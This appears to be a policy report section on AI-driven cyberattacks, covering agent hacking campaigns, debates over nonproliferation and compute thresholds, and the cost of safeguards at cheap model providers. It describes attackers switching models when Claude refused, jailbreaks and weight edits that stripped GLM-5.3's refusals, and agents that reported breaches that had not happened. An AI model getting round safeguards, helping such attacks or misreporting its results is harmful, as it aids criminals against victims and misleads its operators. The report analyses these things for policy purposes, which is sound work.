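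For harms that add up, the average stays the same when attempts tend to succeed or fail together, but bad years are worse. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released an emergency fix for two flaws. According to Mother Jones, programmers had noted this type of flaw decades earlier but thought it too hard to exploit, until researchers using new AI models managed it in August. Several teams then developed exploits, all with AI. The Center for AI Safety reports that after the announcement, the network company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to use the flaws. Whether an attempt worked depended largely on whether the site's owner had installed the fix.

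Damage also levels off when many attackers go after the same victims. If 1,000 sites have a flaw and each attack hits one of them at random, 100 attacks reach about 95 different sites, 1,000 attacks reach 632 and 10,000 attacks reach nearly all of them. The last 9,000 attacks add fewer than 370 victims, though this limit applies only until someone finds another flaw. Several attackers can harm the same victim in different ways, for instance if one steals data and another locks the files, but once a thief has emptied an account, later thieves get nothing from it.

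This helps explain why some measures stayed near their usual levels during a wave of attacks. João (2026), in *The Internet Brief #2*, notes that the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use gained 15 entries between 1 and 16 November, about the usual pace for the year. The list counts each flaw once, however many people exploit it. A single flaw can also lead to a great deal of harm. On 16 November, an attacker used a weakness in Optimizely, a website-testing tool, to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations in a day.

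### One attacker, many attempts

A lower price also lets existing attackers do more. Suppose that an attempt costs $1,000, and that 100 established criminals can spend $10,000 each while 10,000 would-be criminals can spend $100 each. Only the established criminals can afford an attempt, and together they can make 1,000. If 10% of those attempts work, 100 attacks succeed.

Now the price falls to $100, and the number of capable actors rises from 100 to 10,100. The 10,000 newcomers make one attempt each and, at a success rate of 1%, succeed 100 times. The original 100 criminals make 10,000 attempts in total and succeed 1,000 times. Successful attacks have increased 11-fold, and the original 100 criminals are responsible for 91% of them.

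The example assumes that money limits how often an attacker tries. Until recently, the limit was usually the attacker's working hours. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) loosen that limit because hundreds or thousands of them can work in parallel, as Chan points out. Three campaigns that became public in October 2026 show how much agents have loosened it.

| Campaign | Reported targets | Evidence of success | Still unknown |
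|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking criminal | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 breaches, according to a researcher; several companies confirmed an incident | How much data the attacker took |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | More than 2,250 organisations | More than 300 successful sign-ins, according to a security firm | How many organisations the group compromised |
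| CyberCartel, a criminal group | More than 400 financial institutions | Stolen records from at least one institution | How many institutions it breached, and how much money it took |

### More than 100 companies for $5,000

The first campaign comes closest to a direct measurement of *m*, *p* and *c* for one attacker. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge found hackers using about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source system for coordinating AI agents. Through these copies he could watch the attacks as they happened. He gave his report to Reuters, and NDTV ran the Reuters story as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

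The most active hacker started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Over about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into more than 100. They appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, which works out at about $4 per attempt and $50 per success.

A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours, so 100 of them would take about 2,300 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year, not counting failed attempts. Attempts increased because agents worked unsupervised and in parallel.

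The cost per success was about a ninth of the $460 estimated from Kimi K3's results on a simulated network. The criminal's agents often only had to break into a website, while the simulated attack went through an entire corporate network. The agents could also give up on a difficult site and try the next. The lower cost therefore doesn't mean that real companies are easier targets than the simulation.

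Reuters went through the hacker's Cairn records and identified victims that Fagerland had not named. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had responded to the incident and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack had affected a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by one of its suppliers. Two smaller businesses acknowledged breaches, and the other victims did not reply. The evidence for the breaches is therefore strong, but many of them may have done little damage.

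It is less clear how much the price mattered. If tokens had cost ten times as much, $5,000 would have paid for about 120 attempts and perhaps ten breaches. The hacker might still have paid $50,000 for the full campaign if it was profitable enough, but nobody has reported what it earned.

### ARTEX and the stolen ConnectWise credentials

Storm-0940's campaign, which Microsoft described in a blog post on 21 October, is a reason not to treat attempts as a measure of harm. The group used ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks with whatever model the user chooses.

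Between 10 and 14 October, the group's machines guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of their more than 151,000 guesses failed, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports. This illustrates that a high *m* achieves nothing when *p* is zero.

The group instead used stolen credentials belonging to cloud applications from ConnectWise, a company that provides software for managing other companies' computers. It tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations that used the applications, and the one theft had raised its chance of success at all of them. The security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity at almost 1,000 organisations by 17 October, and more than 300 of the attempts had succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply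 chain attack*. How the group stole the credentials is unknown.

Microsoft said that most of the targeting had failed but that the group had gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". It did not say how many, according to *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Microsoft also cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean the group had accessed or taken customer data. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that ConnectWise accepted the attribution to a group aligned with the Chinese state and that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected it.

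It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins went through the targets in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like an ordinary script. Attackers have had such scripts for decades. ARTEX may have saved the group more time on scouting networks and deciding what to do once inside. In several cases, the group went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

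### Four hundred financial institutions in Latin America

The figure of 400 institutions comes from the security startup Straiker, which shared its research with The Information and published a report on 21 October. The report describes a system that CyberCartel built from Claude, Grok and Kimi models to choose targets, plan attacks and collect stolen data.

The number 400 refers to banks targeted, and nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*. Some headlines nonetheless treat all 400 as victims. Straiker found a database of 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers, but did not name the banks, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). The Information confirmed that it had seen records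 of sensitive data from one institution. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* (2026) notes that Straiker gave no figure for successful breaches or stolen money.

CyberCartel has been active since at least 2012 and previously relied mostly on manual work and fixed scripts. Storm-0940 dates from 2021. Cheap AI did not create either actor, so the change in both campaigns was in *m*. The background of the Chinese-speaking criminal is unknown.

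Few earlier cases exist to compare with the 2026 campaigns. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. The 2026 campaigns had between 13 and 75 times as many targets. Part of the increase may reflect the type of attacker, because spies choose targets for their secrets, while criminals will attack almost anyone.

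### Counting the users of one tool

The spread of ARTEX provides rare evidence about *N*. Its developer published it in July 2026. By early November, the security firm Censys had found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About 650 of them looked like copies of the same set-up, which left roughly 815 distinct ones.

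This count is a poor measure of how many criminals use ARTEX. Authorised security testers use it too, as Censys acknowledges in UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*. Only 155 of the machines also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat, and testers use some of those tools as well. The scan also missed every user who had closed their control panel, since ARTEX doesn't need an open one. The number of malicious users could be below 155 or well above 815.

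The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies kept circulating, and by late November the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants. Users by then included several Chinese and North Korean state groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). The article also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which reported that ARTEX had made complex attacks possible for criminals with few resources. So *N* is probably rising along with *m*, though the public evidence is much stronger for *m*.

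Risk is not certain to keep rising with each price cut. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that ARTEX agents could run large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars, but that they still failed and reported successes that had not happened, so someone still has to check which breaches are real. Price cuts also matter little to attackers who use stolen accounts. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in the most significant ARTEX campaign Amazon's cloud division observed, the attackers used stolen keys to AI services to pay for their search for more keys.

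If a few attackers make most of the attempts, stopping one of them prevents far more harm than stopping an average user. Anthropic revoked the credential CyberCartel was using for Claude, which might have ended the campaign if CyberCartel had relied on Claude alone. But CyberCartel had built its system to switch to Kimi when Claude refused a request, and to use attack code it had written in advance when Kimi refused too.

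## Rules aimed at the frontier and rules aimed at a fixed capability

CyberCartel could switch from Claude to Kimi because a second supplier already existed. Access controls stay effective for longer if governments can prevent or delay the appearance of a second supplier. Writers on AI policy disagree about how long governments can do this and what the downsides would be.

### The nonproliferation case

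*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping AI that could cause a catastrophe away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It takes controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as its model.

The first controls would require anyone selling high-end AI chips to have a licence naming the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips' locations match the records. A chip could also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was moved to the wrong country or if its periodic authorisation expired.

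Developers would also have to protect their model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they think keeping out the most capable states is implausible. They think publishing dangerous weights may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because nobody can undo a release. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

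The proposed safeguards for models that the public can use are refusal training, filters, identity checks on customers and mandatory government testing. Each layer is expected to catch some of what the others miss.

Rules target chips first because chips are physical objects and because training computation correlates with benchmark performance across models at over 95%. More computation therefore produces better models, but critics focus on the fact that this correlation doesn't show that a given level of performance will keep requiring the same amount.

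### The bomb that needs less and less uranium

Toner points out that a policy can target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A government might target the frontier to learn how fast the field is moving. Frontier systems need enormous clusters of chips, so they are fairly easy to find. A fixed capability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, gets harder to control as its price falls. A tool may work for only one of these targets. Export controls, for example, can limit how many organisations build clusters of several hundred thousand chips, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

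She asks the reader to imagine that advances in physics kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year they would intrude on more people and still miss more of the bombs. AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not.

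*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The table applies both ends of this range to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The chip counts assume 100 days of training on Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Years from now | Operations at 3-fold a year | Chips | Operations at 60-fold a year | Chips |
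|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | Fewer than 1 |

The last row is a reason to distrust the higher rate over long periods, since at that rate one chip could eventually do in two weeks what now takes 29,000 chips 100 days. But even at the lower rate, a fixed rule eventually stops working. Barnett builds on a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would put clusters of more than 16 H100 chips under supervision. Sixteen chips could train the model in the table after about 6.8 years at the lower rate and 1.8 years at the higher one. Barnett thinks control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

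Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive. He concludes that governments must prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

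### Adaptation buffers

Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer to prepare. Governments could help operators of power grids and hospitals rework their security, for example, or they could stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and she values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private at first. Better forecasting lets preparation start earlier. If tests show six months in advance that a capability is coming, and open models take another four months to match it, defenders have ten months instead of four. She thought tests had already given clear enough warning about models helping novices create known pathogens, and that society had therefore entered the buffer for that capability.

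She does not promise that this will work. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic or geopolitical upheaval. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from an AI system that escapes human control.

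Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to block access indefinitely. Yet they end their chapter by conceding that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and saying that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. That is close to Toner's own view. The two sides still differ over how extensive a control system to build. New security features in chips reach most users only as owners replace their hardware over several years, so a system that relies on those features could do little about a capability that spreads within months.

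### The cost of control

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to how much such controls would require. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are public knowledge and rivals catch up within months.

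AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point about chips, AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect that a government trying to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models first, then paid access to closed ones, and then perhaps what researchers may publish. These restrictions would burden companies and users who have harmed nobody. The US government similarly tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. It used export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations reversed most of these measures.

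Their last objection is that nonproliferation is brittle. If a country relies on it and neglects other defences, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could expose everyone at once.

### What a delay is worth

None of this shows that a temporary restriction is a mistake. Suppose defenders need *T* months from a capability's first appearance to protect the likely targets, and attackers get it after *L* months. If *T* is larger than *L*, society is exposed for *T* − *L* months. A restriction that holds attackers back for another *d* months, up to the end of that period, prevents harm worth

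*d* × *h*,

where *h* is the expected harm per month of exposure. If defenders need 18 months and the lag is 4, exposure lasts 14 months. A six-month delay cuts it to eight. At $1 billion of expected harm a month, the delay is worth $6 billion, even though the restriction fails in the end.

The delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare. If they start work only when attacks begin, society is exposed for 18 months however long the delay, and the restriction merely postpones the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan fear this will happen because a president can restrict a few companies quickly, while strengthening thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

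The formula gives every month of delay the same value, but enforcing a restriction costs more in later months because the capability needs fewer chips and has more potential suppliers. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile at first but not later. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify in advance the point at which too many chips have spread or a model has become too dangerous to contain, and much of the damage is irreversible. He recommends measures that keep later restrictions possible, such as tracking chips and keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places. His argument is persuasive for cheap measures but weaker for expensive ones, because the same uncertainty means the danger may not materialise.

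### Thresholds in current law

Most existing rules for advanced AI are aimed at the frontier. They use a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value and places more duties on whoever exceeds it. The quantity is usually the number of operations used to train a model, which developers can estimate before they start. A threshold based on training operations also spares small companies.

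The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have "high-impact capabilities" and so pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review, and its strictest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

A later, cheaper model with the same capability can fall below both laws' thresholds. The model in the table starts at California's limit, so any improvement in algorithms puts its successor below that limit. The successor falls below the EU's limit after about two years at the lower rate of improvement, or seven months at the higher one. If a small company trains the successor, the revenue test excludes it too.

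Developers have other ways to stay below the limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and Villalobos identified four:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computation each time the model runs

*Beyond Training* also finds that no current regime imposes duties on inference. Someone can therefore get a better result from a modest model by running it longer, without taking on any new duties.

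A threshold set in dollars goes out of date faster than one set in operations, because cheaper chips as well as better algorithms reduce the spending needed to reach a given capability. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years, the cost of training to a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year. Training that cost $100 million would then cost about $24 million after one year and $5.6 million after two.

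### Thresholds that move

Legislators expected these thresholds to go out of date, but they mostly planned for them to rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10²⁶ threshold should increase over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 51*, as of April 2026, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. That wording would permit a lower threshold, but in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models.

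California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it can only advise the legislature to change them, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the US Congress on frontier AI, would apply above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter tiers for developers that have high revenue and have spent at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI over three years. It would let a new Commerce Department official "increase" its thresholds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no power to lower them.

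The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers less as a capability spreads. For weapons, it covers a model's help only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once an open-weight model provides the same help, a later model that provides it may not meet the definition, although the danger to the public is at least as great.

A threshold for a fixed capability would have to fall instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise thresholds quickly and use capability tests to decide where to set them. But as a threshold falls, it covers a growing number of harmless models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposed international agreements. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would begin supervision at 10²² operations. GPT-3, now long obsolete, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, so the rule would cover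 models trained with as little as a thirtieth of that computation.

The other option is to stop algorithms from improving. Barnett accepts that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, perhaps enforced through regular interviews with researchers. Toner's uranium analogy implies this kind of intrusion.

Rising thresholds are still useful against misuse, because tests of the largest models can give the early warning that starts an adaptation buffer. But these thresholds cannot control who has the capability afterwards.

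### Testing the model itself

A rule could instead apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous capability, whatever it cost to train. EU law already allows something close to this. Under Article 51, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can still qualify if evaluations find high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it as equivalent. The provider of a model above that threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model poses none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

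Capability tests are the better match for a fixed capability, but a regulator can run them only after someone has trained the model, and they cover only the dangers their designers thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects them as the main trigger for these reasons. Test results can also go out of date. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a model that passed in January could be fine-tuned into a dangerous one by March. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 improved through post-training alone.

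The number of models is another difficulty. A regulator can thoroughly test the few models at the frontier, but once a capability is cheap, hundreds of developers in many countries may be able to reach it. If the regulator designates a model after its developer has published the weights, it can bind the developer and commercial hosts, but it does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

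### How long rules take

Even a well-designed threshold can take effect too late. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write three sets of detailed rules, longer than the roughly four months by which open models trailed in hacking. Its emergency powers would let the Commerce Secretary act faster, restricting a model provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The first two orders could together last up to about four and a half months, close to the measured lag. They could therefore delay misuse of a closed American model until an open one catches up, but renewing them after that would do little to stop attackers who can use the open one.

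An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have ended its transparency and auditing duties after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date suits a threshold that becomes outdated, because it forces legislators to reconsider the number. But the rule could also lapse just as the capabilities that prompted it become cheap.

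None of these US bills had become law by the end of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. The summary of the original version named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state laws it was aimed at. Anthropic has shared its own draft with members of Congress, and the framework behind that draft is also aimed at the frontier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies only to companies that develop very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

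### Open weights

Rules for frontier developers do not settle what to do about a capable model that anyone can download. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. This is hard to dispute as a point about preventing access, but a law could still reduce the harm by protecting the targets, which is Toner's approach.

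In July 2026 the White House reportedly preferred bans on specific Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A ban could stop American companies from hosting or using a model, but it would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded the model or who rented it from a host abroad. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, twenty-five companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that restrictions would stifle competition and push innovation overseas. Many signatories have a business interest in open models.

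The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal, takes the opposite approach. American developers would receive antitrust protection when they cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This would test the model's capabilities while publication can still be prevented, but only for developers who accept the deal. *An American Answer* also predicts that regular releases would push prices down towards the cost of computing. If so, any dangerous capability that the evaluators missed would quickly become cheap.

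### Inputs that stay scarce

Controls last longer if they apply to something that does not get cheaper along with the model. Chips meet this condition only in part. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Members of Congress also wanted to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. These measures may slow the companies that train the leading open models, and so lengthen the capability lag, but they do not restrict the few chips that a person needs to run a model after its release.

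The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* proposes moving controls to the point where people use models, for example through cloud services and identity checks. This can work as long as attackers depend on a service that checks them.

Biology offers better options, because a weapon needs materials and equipment as well as advice. Toner recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer planned it with a frontier model, a free one or a textbook, so screening still works when the model becomes cheap. Hacking requires no comparable material that a supplier could refuse to sell. An attacker with a model, a computer and an internet connection already has most of what an attack requires, and success depends mainly on how secure the target's software is.

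## Safeguards at low-cost providers

Hackers do not need to order materials from a supplier who could refuse them, so the company that runs the model is often the last business able to turn an attacker away. Many of the cheapest models rarely refuse hacking requests. One explanation is that price competition leaves no money for safeguards, in which case safeguards will weaken as prices fall. But these models are also mostly open-weight and Chinese, and either fact might explain the low refusal rates better than price does.

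### What a provider can do

A provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests. It can also run classifiers, usually smaller models, on users' messages and the main model's answers. It can monitor accounts for signs of abuse, check customers' identities and ban people. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot impose them on everyone once the weights are public.

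| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a user finds a jailbreak | Comes with the weights, but users can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Cover all traffic | Work only where the operator installs them |
| Monitoring | Covers every account | Depends on the host; absent on private machines |
| Identity checks and bans | At the developer's discretion | At each host's discretion |
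| Filtering of training data | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | Lasts, and is harder to undo than refusal training |

### What a safeguard costs

Suppose a classifier costs $0.05 per million tokens it reads. That is 0.25% of the price at a provider that charges $20 per million tokens, and 50% at one that charges $0.10. If the cheaper provider normally makes a profit of $0.02 per million tokens, the classifier turns that into a loss of $0.03. The provider would have to charge $0.15 to restore its profit, while a rival without a classifier could still charge $0.10.

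The provider pays for a safeguard, but other people get most of the benefit. A hospital that escapes an attack, for example, does not pay the provider that blocked it. A provider that competes on price therefore gains by leaving the safeguard out, unless customers, courts or regulators penalise it for doing so.

Some safeguards have a fixed cost per customer or per company. If an identity check costs $1, it takes 0.1% of the revenue from a customer who spends $1,000 and 10% from one who spends $10. A team that investigates abuse for $2 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion a year and 40% at a host that earns $5 million. These costs are a burden on small companies, but a large provider with low prices could still afford them.

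*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results for its own system, which uses one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. In automated tests, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

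The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), screens every exchange with a check that needs very little computation and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It adds about 1% to the computation and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The added computation fell more than 20-fold in roughly a year.

A provider that refuses harmless requests can lose customers to competitors. Someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests a month would get about four extra refusals a month at the first system's rate, and one every two months at the successor's. In practice, the refusals mostly affect people whose work is close to the blocked subject, such as chemists, and a single refusal may interrupt an AI agent in the middle of a long job.

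The table compares a classifier with a fixed cost per token to Anthropic's two systems. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a provider's price equals its computing cost and that Anthropic's percentages would hold for any model.

| Price per million tokens | Classifier with a fixed cost | First Anthropic system (23.7%) | Successor (about 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.05 | $4.74 | $0.20 |
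| $2 | $0.05 | $0.47 | $0.02 |
| $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.024 | $0.001 |

Anthropic measured these percentages on its own models, so they may not hold for cheaper ones. If they did, the successor would cost the cheapest provider a tenth of a cent per million tokens, too little for price competition to justify leaving it out. The cheap first check uses the main model's internal activity, so its cost should shrink with the model, but the stronger classifier is a separate model and costs the same whatever it protects. If that classifier cost $0.50 per million tokens and processed 1% of the traffic, it would add half a cent per million tokens on average, or 5% of a $0.10 price. A provider could probably bear that, though a host with thin margins would feel the added cost.

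Classifiers get cheaper for the same reasons as the models they protect. If both prices fall tenfold, the classifier's share of the total stays the same. Falling prices make safeguards less affordable only if the main model gets cheaper faster than the classifier, for example because recognising attackers' disguised requests still requires a large model.

Anthropic's figures come from systems aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few customers have reason to ask about in detail. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often send the same requests, so an equally strict filter would turn away many more paying customers. The lost business may deter providers more than the computing bill.

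### How the cheap models behave in tests

In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

Later Chinese models do better on requests of this kind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose.

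Other evaluators found that models refused few technical tasks. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but too rarely to hinder the tests. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

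A refusal rate of zero on such tasks is weaker evidence of negligence than it looks, because security teams also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Closed models do this work too. The firm A Security tested seven models in a system that attacks web applications containing planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% of the flaws per run. The model's safeguards therefore cannot have blocked much of the work.

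In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. Wrong advice may have held back the novices in the laboratory trial, so a model that answers sensitive questions does not necessarily help the people who ask them.

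The most damaging figures come from Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to @IT's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, two techniques that leave the model unchanged worked in 64% and 92% of tests, while the 100% result came from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals. @IT therefore warns against reading 100% as a general failure rate.

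The alteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours, worth about $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused between 2% and 12% of harmful requests on three public tests and lost little ability on the tests Anthropic ran. The money only has to be spent once, because other users can use an altered copy after someone publishes it.

Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, overstates the case when it describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". Tom's Hardware reports that the official model refuses about as often as Anthropic's own models when users don't try to get around the refusals. Z.ai had evidently trained the model to refuse, but that training fails when users try to circumvent it, and a downloaded copy has no classifier as a second safeguard. Outsiders can't give Claude the test that produced the 100% figure, because its weights are private.

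### Price, openness and priorities

Most of these results compare expensive, closed American models with cheap, open Chinese ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of price. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models as the public gets them, including any classifiers their developers use. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with nothing added, and it cautions that they might behave differently when hosted by Z.ai, DeepSeek or others. The comparison is fair from the point of view of an attacker choosing a model, but it is weak evidence of how much each company invests in safeguards, because classifiers do not come with a downloaded model.

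Kimi K3 is a partial exception. UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before the planned release of its weights, when Moonshot AI still controlled access. The company could have run classifiers or cut off a session, but its safeguards did not stop the attacks. Unless Moonshot had given the institutes special access, open weights cannot explain that failure.

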